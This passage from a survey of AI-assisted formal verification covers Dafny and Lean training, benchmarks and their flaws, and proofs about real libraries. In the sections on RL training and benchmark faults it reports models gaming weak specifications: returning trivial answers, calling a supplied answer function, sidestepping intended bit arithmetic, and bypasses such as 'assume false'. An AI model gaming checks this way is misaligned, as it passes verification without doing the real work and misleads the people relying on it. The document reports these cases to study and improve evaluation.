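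Splitting a proof into lemmas also gave mixed results. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a thesis from the same research group, Tan (2026) used GPT-5.3 Codex on 26 Lean tasks that an initial run had failed to solve. Writing each solution directly, with up to five repairs, solved 12 tasks for about $19. Tan also tested a system that split each proof into smaller claims, split those again if necessary, and used another model to decide which branches to abandon. It solved 18 tasks for about $133. An early version that split proofs but lacked a strong repair loop solved only 7.

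The advantage disappeared on a harder set of 30 tasks from verifying a Rust cryptographic library. The direct method solved 3 of them, or 5 when the model could use Lean's tools for inspecting goals and finding lemmas. An unfinished run of the recursive system had solved 2. Tan found that it often used its budget on claims that didn't help complete the proof. Splitting a task into pieces is harder for programs than in pure mathematics, because changing the code changes what has to be proved, and the pieces have to fit back together in one file.

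### Training a model to write Dafny

Tan also trained models by reinforcement learning, basing the reward mainly on the result of Dafny's check. In the first experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters received full reward for a verified program and a small reward for one that compiled. Its average reward on problems outside the training set rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

Much of this turned out to be misleading. One problem's specification required only that the answer be at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a function that computed the right answer, and the model called it. The division specification would be too weak, like the first one, if it required only a = q·b + r, since q = 0 and r = a would satisfy it. Dafny correctly accepted these programs, but the model learned little from them about writing verified software.

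Tan then used another language model to rate 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 whose specifications seemed faithful, did not give away too much of the answer and were not trivial. The average reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training. Removing the easy rewards left the model with few successes to learn from.

In a later run, the model could make four attempts at each problem and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. Solving a problem in fewer attempts earned a larger reward. The trained model verified 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts. But this model was larger, with 30 billion parameters, and Tan had also changed the training method and the reward, so the rise from 9.7% to 31.1% is weak evidence of how much the feedback helped.

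The model seems to have learned to write better first attempts but hardly learned to repair failed ones. In 320 logged runs on held-out problems, its first attempt succeeded 87 times, and it repaired only 3 of the 233 that failed. After a failure, it often replaced its program with almost nothing. In one of the successful repairs, for a program that finds the maximum of an array, the model's fourth attempt replaced a weak invariant with much the same facts as in the largest-number loop. Repairs were much more common in AxDafny and in Yao's experiments, which used far more capable general-purpose models without special training.

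### Programs that are easier to verify

If a correct program resists verification, a system can write a different one. Here is division as a recursive function:

```
function Div(a: int, b: int): (int, int)
  requires a >= 0 && b > 0
{
  if a < b then (0, a)
  else
    var (q, r) := Div(a - b, b);
    (q + 1, r)
}
```

This version needs no loop invariant because the proof can use the specification instead. It can assume that the inner call meets the specification, so a − b = q·b + r and r is between 0 and b − 1. Adding b to both sides gives a = (q + 1)·b + r, which is what the proof must show for the outer call. If a is less than b, the quotient is 0 and the remainder is a.

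*Diversifying to Verify* (Yu and Martins, 2026) measured how much the choice between recursion and loops, and between arrays and linked lists, affects whether a program can be verified. GPT models wrote four programs for each of 73 tasks, one for each combination, then added invariants and lemmas for Why3, a verifier that passes verification conditions to SMT solvers. All 292 programs had passed 20 tests, but only 96 verified at first, and 154 after two rounds of repair.

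| Style | Verified, out of 73 |
|---|---|
| Recursion on arrays | 44 |
| Recursion on lists | 40 |
| Loops on arrays | 35 |
| Loops on lists | 35 |

At least one of the four versions verified for 49 tasks, five more than for the best single style. Some of that gain may come from having four chances instead of one. The difference between recursion and loops is more informative, and Yu and Martins explain it much as the division example suggests. Many specifications are themselves recursive, so a recursive program follows the same structure, while a loop needs an invariant that summarizes everything done so far.

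Of the 138 programs that remained unverified, 62 were one unproved goal away from verification. One of these found the longest stretch of an array in which the numbers alternately rise and fall. The verifier lacked the fact that such a stretch still alternates if its last element is removed. Once Yu and Martins added lemmas for this and a related step, the proof succeeded with no change to the code.

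The array and list versions are "equivalent" only in that their separate specifications are meant to describe the same task. Yu and Martins did not prove that the specifications agree.

### Solvers, proof assistants and tests

The language also affects how hard the job is. On a large benchmark from 2025, models together solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, according to Tan, and 27% of the Lean tasks, according to Yao. The two sets of tasks differed, but a gap like this is unsurprising because Lean proofs take more work. Models have also been trained on little code in either language. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million in Python.

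When a proof fails, though, a proof assistant often gives more help. In the division example, Dafny points to the postcondition it could not prove. Lean or Rocq would show the assumptions a = q·b + r and r < b, with 0 ≤ r still to prove, which makes the missing fact easy to see. Dafny can produce a counterexample for some failures, but if the solver runs out of time, the user may learn nothing about the cause. Multiplying two variables, as in q·b, often causes trouble because no algorithm can decide every statement about products of whole numbers.

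*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) reports this difference in a larger project, in which an AI agent built an interpreter for 47 instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The agent wrote the specifications, code and proofs with no human help after the start. With Rocq, it finished within 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines, which a tool then translated into 2,848 lines of C++. The agent proved, for example, that the address after a certain jump instruction is always even, and that particular instructions leave certain parts of the machine's state unchanged. The proofs cover only the properties the agent chose to state, and they assume that the translation to C++ is correct. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran for 12 hours on automatically generated inputs without crashing.

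With Dafny, the same agent wrote 2,070 lines in 30 minutes but could not verify them all. The solver kept timing out, and the agent tried one reformulation after another without knowing what was wrong. With Rocq, each failed step left the agent a specific goal to work on. Fang and Xiong conclude that explicit proofs suit AI agents better. One project is limited evidence for that, and AxDafny's results show that Dafny's messages are often good enough for small programs. Seeing the open goal probably helps more as programs grow and timeouts become more common.

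A system can also use both kinds of tool. Feng and colleagues built LeetProof on Velvet, a verifier inside Lean that supports loops and invariants written as in Dafny. LeetProof first turns a natural-language description into a specification. Then it writes a program with invariants and runs it on random inputs, checking every invariant on every pass through a loop. Solvers and Lean's automation prove as many of the remaining conditions as they can, and a language model proves the rest as ordinary Lean theorems.

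Feng and colleagues test invariants because a failed proof could mean that the invariant is false or just hard to prove. One task was to decide whether an array is a rotated sorted list, such as 4, 1, 2, 3. The program counts the places where a number is followed by a smaller one, and the correct invariant is that the counter equals the number of such places so far. When Feng and colleagues changed "equals" to "is less than", random testing immediately found an array that refuted it. For the correct version, automation proved 14 of the 18 conditions and left four for the model. Feng and colleagues also tried relying on proof attempts throughout, but this took far more resources than testing, even for simple tasks.

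One experiment compared LeetProof with a system that wrote ordinary Lean code and proved it directly. Both used GPT-5.2, the same specifications and a budget of $5 per problem. LeetProof fully verified 28 of 50 problems, and the direct method 17. LeetProof left another 18 programs with incomplete proofs, and the direct method left 30. Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, finished all 18 of LeetProof's and 23 of the direct method's. When both systems used Claude Opus 4.6 on half of the problems, LeetProof verified 10 and the direct method 7.

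The direct method still did better on four problems. One was to reverse the letters in a text while leaving every other character in place. In ordinary Lean, a recursive program handles the skipped characters naturally. LeetProof wrote a loop that moves inwards from both ends of the text, and its invariant was so complicated that the model ran out of budget before completing the proof.

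## What do the benchmarks measure, and how far have scores moved?

A score of 90% on one benchmark can be less impressive than 40% on another. The benchmarks differ mainly in how much they give the system at the start. Some supply a theorem and require only its proof. Others supply a program without its annotations, only a specification, or only an English description. The newest require work inside a software project's whole repository.

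### What the system receives and what it must produce

miniF2F and PutnamBench contain competition problems in mathematics, already translated for a proof assistant. The 244 problems that Ren and colleagues used are miniF2F's test set, and PutnamBench takes harder problems from a contest for undergraduates. A problem counts as solved if the checker accepts a proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, report that the best miniF2F score rose from 50% in mid-2024 to 99.6% in August 2025, so the test can no longer separate the best systems.

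In DafnyBench, a model has to supply only a program's missing invariants and assertions. The original paper, *DafnyBench* (2024), counts a program as a failure if it verifies only because the model added `assume false` or switched verification off.

In the Vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, the model has to write the program as well. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, of which 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They come from programming exercises, the documentation of a numerical library and earlier benchmarks, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 remained. In one task, the model has to add two numbers written as lists of bits. It receives a definition of the number that a list represents, and a specification that if both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output must too and must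 represent their sum. The model writes the function and the proof, and receives the checker's errors after each failure. AlgoVeri, from Zhao and colleagues, has the same kind of task for textbook algorithms, from heaps to maximum flow.

CLEVER and VERINA start from an English description, so the model also writes the specification. In CLEVER, the model must prove that its specification is equivalent to a reference written by a person, and then that its program meets the reference. VERINA compares specifications mostly by testing them. Many researchers use only the later stages of VERINA and give the model the specification.

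Three benchmarks work at repository scale. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes theorems from 23 Lean projects on subjects such as compilers and cryptographic protocols, and the model has to prove each one using the project's own definitions. Tan built Dalek Bench from a project to verify a Rust cryptographic library. Its 190 tasks include 4,933 helper theorems, which the model must also prove. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) also removes the code, so an agent has to write 743 functions across 43 repositories and prove 2,705 specifications. A repository counts only if the agent proves every specification in it.

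For the newest benchmarks, the table gives only the first results.

| Benchmark | Problems | Rule for success | Early score | Later score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 244 competition problems in the test set | Checker accepts a proof | 50%, best system, mid-2024 | 99.6%, Seed-Prover, August 2025 | Bursuc and colleagues |
| PutnamBench | 1,709 formal statements | Checker accepts a proof | Over 50%, Seed-Prover, August 2025 | Nearly 88%, Seed-Prover 1.5, by May 2026 | Bursuc and colleagues; Tan |
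| DafnyBench | 782 programs, mostly from GitHub | Dafny verifies the program, with no bypass | 68%, Claude 3 Opus, June 2024 | 92.7%, AxDafny with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026 | Yao; Breen and colleagues |
| Vericoding | 12,504 specifications | Code and proof pass within 5 attempts (10 for big-number tasks) | Dafny 67.5%, Claude Opus 4.1; Verus 30.9% and Lean 17.9%, GPT-5; September 2025 | 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks, GPT-5.4 with 50 calls, May 2026 | Tan; Yao |
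| AlgoVeri | 77 algorithms in three languages | Code and proof pass, and a model confirms the algorithm | Dafny 42.9%, Verus 11.7%, Lean 11.7%, GPT-5.3 Codex, 2026 | | Zhao and colleagues |
| CLEVER | 161 Python exercises | Specification matches the reference, and code meets it | 1 of 161, several systems, 2025 | 59 of 161, best of three agents, May 2026 | Sosso and colleagues, discussed below |
| VERINA, specification supplied | 189 small programs | Code and proof pass | 15.3%, Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025 | 96.3%, GPT-5.4 with 50 calls, May 2026 | Tan; Yao |
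| VeriSoftBench | 500 theorems | One of 8 attempts passes, with up to 3 repairs each | 34.8%, Gemini 3 Pro, 2026 | | Xin and colleagues |
| Dalek Bench | 190 tasks | Main theorem and all helpers proved | 5 of 30 tried, May 2026 | | Tan |
| Vero | 43 repositories | Every specification proved within 90 minutes | 27 of 43, GPT-5.5, August 2026 | | Ye and colleagues |

### The model, the software around it and the number of attempts

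The 17.9% and 95.0% scores in Lean come from different sets of tasks and different setups. Yao used three groups of tasks and left out those whose specifications a model had written from English or from ordinary Python code. On Yao's 423 tasks, GPT-5 had solved 22.5% in 2025. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% under almost the same rules, but with its reasoning switched off, whereas the earlier run may have allowed reasoning. GPT-5.4 reached 95.0% only in the fuller setup described in the previous section, with 50 calls.

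The new setup accounted for most of the difference, but only for a model that could use it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, solved none of the tasks under the old rules and 24.6% with 50 calls. The way test software reads answers can also affect a score. The old software graded only the first block of code in each response, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than one block in 54% of its responses, often a draft followed by a correction that the software ignored.

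Scores also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves each problem in 10% of its attempts, it scores 10% at pass@1 and 57% at pass@8. Xin and colleagues allow eight attempts at each theorem and three repairs of each attempt, so the model can submit up to 32 proofs per theorem.

The best-known scores for the Vericoding benchmark, 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it, which allows 45 attempts on most tasks. The table gives the scores of the best single models instead. Bursuc and colleagues also write that DafnyBench scores rose from 68% to 96% in about a year, but the 68% is for one model and the 96% is for several together. According to Tan, the best single model in that comparison reached about 89%.

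Budgets also differ between models in the same table. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Codex 8 rounds of repair and Gemini 3 Flash 15, so the models' Dafny scores of 42.9% and 40.3% can't be compared fairly. In *Vero*, Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 8 repositories, but it was often still writing proofs when its 90 minutes ran out.

A program that verifies on the 32nd attempt is as good as one that verifies on the first, but the user also pays for the 31 failed attempts. A score reported without the number of attempts allowed doesn't show that cost.

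### Why the same model scores higher in Dafny

The Vericoding benchmark contains different tasks in each language, so its gap between Dafny and Lean could come from the tasks. AlgoVeri rules out this explanation by using the same 77 algorithms, with matching specifications, in each language. The gap remains, with GPT-5.3 Codex solving 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the other languages.

Zhao and colleagues examined the errors models make in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In Dafny, models usually write valid code and the solver handles the routine steps, so most of the remaining work is on the logic. In Verus, models often get stuck before they reach the logic, because their code has to follow Rust's strict memory rules and often fails to compile. In Lean, models have to find the individual proof steps, and they sometimes invent tactics or lemmas that don't exist.

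The order of difficulty between Verus and Lean varied by model. Before the check on algorithms, GPT-5.3 Codex passed 23.4% of the tasks in Lean and 14.3% in Verus, while Gemini 3 Flash passed 9.1% in Lean and 26.0% in Verus. Lean was also at a disadvantage because Zhao and colleagues kept the specifications' definitions the same in all three languages, even where a Lean user would normally choose another form.

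For small programs, the gap between Lean and Dafny scores looks more like a difference in effort than a limit on what models can prove. The best single model in 2025 solved 34.9% of one group of Lean tasks and 90.7% of the Dafny versions. In Yao's longest runs, GPT-5.4 solved 96.5% of the same Lean tasks. It is unknown whether more effort would also close the gap on AlgoVeri's harder algorithms.

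### Solutions that models may have seen

A model can also do well because its training data contained the answers. DafnyBench is especially vulnerable to this because its programs come largely from public code on GitHub. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes it as "scraped from the internet". The theorems in VeriSoftBench come from public repositories too. Xin and colleagues hid the proofs from the model during the test, but they couldn't remove them from earlier training data.

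Ye and colleagues reduced this risk by writing new Lean versions of their repositories. Thirty of the 43 started as ordinary Python, which had no proofs to memorize. The other 13 had already been verified in Dafny, Verus or Rocq, so a model might reproduce the idea of a proof from its training data, but not the Lean text.

It is unclear how much leakage has raised scores. Yao's results suggest that leakage explains little of the rise in Lean scores. If GPT-5.4 had memorized most of the solutions, it should have solved far more than 24.6% of the tasks under the old rules.

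A related problem is that scores can depend on help tailored to the benchmark. *VeriBase* (2026) describes libraries of ready-made code and theorems for four benchmarks, each built from part of the benchmark it serves. The VERINA library has 114 theorems about operations such as sorting. A score that depends on this library is weaker evidence about software that doesn't resemble VERINA, although using the library isn't leakage if the test tasks stay separate, and real projects have libraries too.

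### When the test is wrong

Some benchmark specifications are faulty, which can lower or raise scores. Every model fails if no program can meet the specification, and a useless program can pass if the specification is too weak, as Tan found when training models on Dafny tasks. Bursuc and colleagues checked a random sample of their translated specifications and found a few with trivial solutions. They kept some broken specifications in the full collection because repairing them is part of real verification work.

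Feng and colleagues looked for faults by running specifications on the benchmarks' own test cases. They checked that each specification accepted valid inputs and correct outputs, and that it allowed only one output. Testing VERINA took nine minutes and found 13 faults. Adding the prover Aristotle raised the total to 16 of 189. In CLEVER, testing alone found 18 of 161.

The real number in CLEVER was much higher. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on the whole benchmark and asked them to report tasks that seemed impossible, with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers concluded that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Four more tasks were impossible because of errors in other fixed parts of the files.

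These errors had made models look much worse than they were. Of the tasks with sound specifications, the best agent completed 96.2% from start to finish. Under CLEVER's official rule, no agent completed more than 59 of the 161 tasks.

Part of the difference comes from the rule. Suppose a task asks for the largest number in a list. One specification forbids empty lists, and another requires the answer 0 for them. Both are reasonable readings of the English, but they aren't equivalent, so CLEVER would reject whichever one differed from the reference. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks of this kind. They tried to get around the problem by having Claude write up to four readings of each of 105 tasks, but only 15 of the 290 candidates matched the reference. The rule can also accept nonsense, because two specifications that no program can meet are logically equivalent, and a proof of their equivalence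 would pass.

VERINA avoids some of this by using tests, but the test software can fail. In *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), four sets of VERINA runs produced 469 results that did not pass. The test software reported an error in 357 of them, and the other 112 lacked enough evidence to show that the specification was wrong.

In *Vero*, Ye and colleagues let an agent that suspects a faulty task submit a proof that no program meets a specification, that several specifications contradict each other, or that the reference program violates one. Lean checks these proofs like any others, and they exposed several errors that the human reviewers had missed. The method cannot catch a specification that is possible to meet but describes the wrong behavior.

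Even a correct specification may let a model avoid the intended work. In one attempt logged by Yao, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to add two numbers written as strings of bits, and it converted both to integers, added them and converted the result back. The specification allows this because Lean's integers have no size limit, but the solution skips the bit arithmetic that a cryptographic library would need. AlgoVeri's extra check is meant to catch such substitutions, along with outright cheating. It rejected half of the Lean solutions by GPT-5.3 Codex that had passed the compiler.

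### From single functions to whole programs

When Dafny verifies a method that calls another, it uses only the called method's specification, not its code. Suppose the division method from the previous section specified only that a = q·b + r and r < b. It would still verify. Now suppose a hash table calls this method and stores each item at position r in an array of length b. Dafny has to show that r is at least 0, but it can't, because the division method's specification doesn't include that condition. The hash table fails to verify, although its code is correct and the division method never returns a negative r.

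Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local Success Does Not Compose*, tested this with DafnyCOMP, a benchmark of programs with two to five functions that depend on each other. The model has to write specifications that work across all of them. Models that did well on single functions struggled with these programs. The programs are somewhat artificial, though. In an early version described in *Re:Form* (2025), software chained together random single-function exercises, and a language model assembled each chain into a program and translated it into Dafny.

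*Vero* shows a similar gap in code taken from real projects. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories, or 63%. The completion rate is even this high because the failures cluster in certain repositories. If they were independent, the model would complete a repository of average size, with 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 tries. Of the 16 unfinished repositories, nine had more than ten specifications still to prove, and those within a repository often needed the same few invariants. No model was able to complete any of the ten hardest repositories, even when given the reference code.

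Ye and colleagues also measured what made a specification hard to prove. If one successful proof had needed no helper lemmas, the other runs that wrote their own code proved the same specification 84% of the time. If it had needed a chain of four or more lemmas, each relying on the one before, they succeeded 51% of the time. Specifications that involved several modules were barely harder than others. Having to use the project's own definitions or reason about repeated calls to one function mattered more. The main difficulty therefore seems to be building up a theory of the program, and splitting the program into neat modules may help less than one would hope.

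On VeriSoftBench, too, Gemini 3 Pro had less trouble finding the right material than using it. It solved 41.0% of the theorems when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when given as much of the repository as would fit in its context window. Even the harder condition made the search easier, because Xin and colleagues always included the relevant material when a repository was too large to fit.

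Skill in mathematics did not always carry over. Goedel-Prover-V2, an open model trained to write mathematical proofs in Lean, solved under 6% in both conditions. Aristotle solved 69% of a separate set of 100 theorems, but Gemini 3 Pro solved 65% of the same set without specialized training.

### The levels proposed in 2024

In December 2024, AI researchers proposed scales for rating AI's ability at formal reasoning, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Two of these scales are the most relevant here.

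| Level | Proving theorems | Verifying software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check a formal proof | Write code without verifying it |
| 1 | Suggest definitions, lemmas and steps to a person | Verify simple properties of small programs |
| 2 | Automate narrow kinds of goal with hand-written tactics | Verify and synthesize entire projects with complex properties |
| 3 | Prove simple theorems in any field | Maintain proofs as the system changes |
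| 4 | Plan and carry out formalization projects | Help users write, explain and debug specifications |
| 5 | Solve problems and discover mathematics beyond the human level | |

At the time, the best systems were at level 3 in mathematics, and the proposal treated level 5 as out of reach for all of them. AI systems have since reached level 4, most clearly with the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in August 2026. They have also solved problems that people could not. Tan mentions two by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for decades until Aristotle proved them. Level 5 also includes finding worthwhile new problems, which has no accepted test.

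Progress in software is less even. Results on DafnyBench, VERINA and the sound part of CLEVER show that systems have reached level 1. *Vero* shows that they can reach level 2 on some repositories of moderate size, but not reliably. Level 3 has no established benchmark. Agents already do some level 4 work for small functions, and the best of them wrote a defensible specification for 98.8% of CLEVER's tasks. That figure rests mainly on the agents' own judgement, which Sosso and colleagues inspected. A system can therefore be useful at level 4 before it has mastered level 2.

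### What the benchmarks leave out

The clearest gap in the benchmarks is proof maintenance. Almost every benchmark tests whether a model can prove something once, but real code keeps changing, and one change to less than 5% of seL4's code took about a person-year to re-verify. The 2024 proposal suggested building tests from the histories of verified projects. A test could give the model a real code change and require it to repair the proofs that the change broke. Ye and colleagues list maintenance as future work.

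*Vero* also leaves out concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. There is some evidence that these are much harder. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested three models with VeriFast, a verifier that requires detailed annotations about memory. The models' output verified for 51% of the simpler functions, but only about 12% of those with concurrency and a similar share of those with loops. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.5, was old by 2026, so current models may do better.

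Specifications are hard to score for quality because there is often no single right answer. One promising method uses tests inside the verifier. Suppose a test calls the largest-number function on the list 3, 1, 2 and asserts that the result is 3. Dafny has to prove this from the function's postconditions alone. If they require only that no number in the list is greater than the result, the proof fails, because 4 would also be allowed. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used such tests on 110 Dafny programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote specifications and annotations that passed for 98.2% of the programs within eight attempts, and the tests consistently exposed weak postconditions. But somebody has to choose the examples, and a specification could still be wrong for inputs they don't cover.

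VeriBench asks models to turn Python programs into verified Lean. Its *veribench launch* page contrasts a Lean file that only checks a few examples with one that proves a general property, and the benchmark is designed to reward the proof.

Few benchmarks report the cost per verified program, but Yao's figures allow an estimate. With ten calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 255 of 423 tasks for about $65 in total, or about 26 cents per verified program, including the cost of the failures. Under the old rules, the success rate was less than half as high, but the cost per verified program was similar, at about 23 cents. The 26-cent figure is somewhat too low because it leaves out the cost of rereading earlier parts of a conversation. It also covers only small programs whose specifications already existed, so it excludes the work of writing a specification and checking that it is the right one.

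## What has happened when AI was set to verify real software?

Most real software, unlike most benchmark tasks, has no specification, so anyone verifying an existing library first has to decide what to prove about it. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem published the largest attempt so far, which covers 123 open-source libraries. They took their specifications from tests that programmers had already written.

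### From fuzz tests to theorems

Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find ones that make it crash. For each test, a programmer writes a short entry point that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and passes it to part of the library, such as the function that reads an XML file. The 123 libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs such tests on open-source software.

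Random inputs can miss rare cases. Suppose a file format stores the length of a name as a 32-bit number n, and a library reserves n + 1 bytes of memory before copying the name there. If n is 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits in 32 bits, n + 1 wraps around to 0, so the library reserves no memory and the copied name overwrites other data. Random values of n would trigger this bug about once in 4.3 billion tries. Fuzzers do better because they deliberately try extreme values and keep inputs that reach new parts of the code, but some bugs need a combination of values that a fuzzer may not hit in years.

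Every entry point implies a specification, which is that the program should not crash whatever the bytes are. For a compiled program P, the theorem is roughly:

for every input d under 64 MB, P exits normally when run on d

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude took a few weeks to prove that 239 fuzz-test entry points exit normally, which rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Rocq's kernel checked the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines.

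The theorems are about compiled code for RISC-V, the open processor design, rather than the C source. This makes the proofs longer, but nobody has to trust the compiler, because a proof would have failed if the compiler had introduced a crash. One model of the processor also works for every library, so existing code doesn't have to be rewritten in a language made for verification.

Attempting a proof can also reveal bugs. In the example with the name, a prover would have to show that the reserved memory is large enough, and would get stuck on the case where n + 1 is 0. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports bugs that had gone undetected for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that there were hundreds of them and that Claude also prepared the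 fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow, a write past the end of reserved memory, in the widely used XML library libexpat.

If an entry point needed a fix, the theorem holds only for the repaired program, so it does not protect users of the old version. Claude could not prove some other entry points. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes. It has invited others to check them, which matters because the company is reporting on its own product.

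### What a no-crash theorem leaves open

The study covers about two entry points per library on average. The proofs don't cover any function that a library's entry points never call.

A program can also satisfy the theorem and still be wrong. For example, an XML reader that ignored its input and stopped at once would never crash. Some fuzz tests contain assertions about the result, which make the theorem stronger, but it still covers only what the test's author chose to check. The method could cover so many libraries largely because "does not crash" means much the same for an XML reader and an image decoder, so nobody had to work out what each library was for.

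The model of the computer is restricted too. Each program runs as a single thread on a simplified Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. It is statically linked, meaning all the library code it needs is built into one file. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically, so the program loads shared code when it starts. They also mostly use glibc, the usual C library on Linux, while the study used a smaller one called musl.

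So the proofs cover different machine code from what most people's computers run. They are still good evidence about the source code, where most bugs are, because a source-level overflow that could crash the program on x86 would usually do so on RISC-V as well. But they don't rule out a mistake by the x86 compiler, and many libraries contain separate, hand-optimized code for particular processors.

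*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) illustrates the difference with `strcmp`, a function that compares two pieces of text. It has 14 instructions and 4 jumps in musl compiled for RISC-V, but 316 instructions and 45 jumps in the version glibc selected on the x86 processor in Leip's project. The function can't be avoided, because glibc calls it during startup, before the program's own code begins. Before that point, plain C programs execute about ten times as many distinct instructions with glibc on x86 as with musl on RISC-V.

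Leip's team began in mid-September 2026, combining AI models with expert guidance, and by the end of October had a proof covering every complete run of one x86 program with glibc, including start-up, memory allocation, input and output. But the program is single-threaded and statically linked, and the theorem assumes one specific processor model. The theorem also does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, and it guarantees a specified ending only if execution reaches the program's own code. This is a much smaller result than the one for 239 entry points, but it suggests that the restriction to RISC-V was for convenience and not a fundamental barrier.

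### Proving that the output is right

Compression has an unusually simple specification of correctness. lean-zip is an implementation of zlib, a standard compression format, that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean with little human guidance. Its main theorem is

decompress(compress(d)) = d

for every input d under 1 GB. Anyone can read this and see that it matters, which is rare for a specification. But it leaves out more than one might expect. A "compressor" that returned the data unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also concerns only files that lean-zip compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send the decompressor a file made by other means.

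kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a programmer fuzzed lean-zip. In 105 million runs, the code generated from the Lean program had no memory errors of any kind. The campaign still found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. The other was a denial-of-service bug, which lets an attacker stop a program from working. So the proved part held up very well under attack, and the bugs were in the parts that the proof took for granted or did not mention.

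Anthropic's study included a stronger theorem about the same format. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines zlib. A compressor that returned its input unchanged would fail this test because its output would not be in the right format. The specification again came from people, who had published it decades earlier, although a person or an AI had to translate it into logic.

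Most programs have no written standard like zlib's. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language in Rust, and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The description itself could be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs in both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, leaving roughly 850 programs with different results, which OpenNET describes as known edge cases. Testing took the place of the written standard used for zlib, but it can only check approximately that the description is right.

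### Is the proof about the program or about a copy?

Lean can prove theorems only about things defined in Lean, so somebody has to bring a C or Rust program into Lean before verifying it. If the Lean version behaves differently from the original, the theorem may not hold for the original. The Anthropic study avoids translating each program by defining the processor in Lean once and feeding that definition the real machine code. Other projects translate each program, and the quality of the translation varies a lot.

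In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used existing tools to translate Rust into Lean automatically. Their company, Runtime Verification, applied this pipeline to eight pieces of cryptographic code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero. This code is used in systems that let one computer prove to another that it ran a program correctly, without the second computer rerunning it.

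One of the functions belongs to a procedure that shrinks a large problem in rounds. All sizes are powers of two, and the function works with the exponents. Suppose the current size is 2²⁰, the final size is 2⁵, and a round can shrink the problem by at most a factor of 2⁴. The function returns the smaller of the distance to the target, 15, and the limit, 4, so it returns 4. If there is another target on the way, the function also accounts for the distance to that one.

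People wrote two theorems about this function and left them unproved. The first is that the result never exceeds the limit, and the second is that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved both. It also found that the first theorem did not need the assumption that the current size is larger than the final one. That assumption keeps the subtraction from going below zero, but if the subtraction did fail, the function would return no result, and the theorem is only about the results it returns.

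The second theorem, as Klaus and colleagues state it, covers only calls with no intermediate target. The same bound holds for calls that have one, because the code then takes the smaller of two distances, but the theorem doesn't prove this. A reader who saw only the theorem's name, which refers to respecting the target distance, could easily assume it covered both cases.

The AI provers had a modest role in this project, reliably handling case splits, simple arithmetic and the routine clutter that the translation produces. People wrote the specifications, found the loop invariants and proved the harder algebraic identities. Klaus and colleagues stress that their evidence is two theorems and some informal experiments. AI has also taken on more of the work since then. The libraries in Anthropic's study contain many loops that need invariants, and by October Claude was writing the proofs for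 those loops.

Automatic translation also has gaps. When the tools could not handle a function, the team sometimes rewrote it in a simpler form and verified the simpler version. An independent analysis found that one of the tools, Hax, mistranslates certain patterns, so the team used it only for simple functions. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that the pipeline does not prove memory safety. It relies on Rust's compiler for that, and it excludes "unsafe" Rust, in which programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks.

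AI agents can also write the Lean version themselves. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line. One function calculates the length of a Python range. The range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3 contains 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the C code calculates its length as 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. Lean's whole numbers have no size limit, so the copy has to use special versions of addition and subtraction that wrap around as C's do. With ordinary addition and subtraction, the copy would look right but be wrong for very large numbers.

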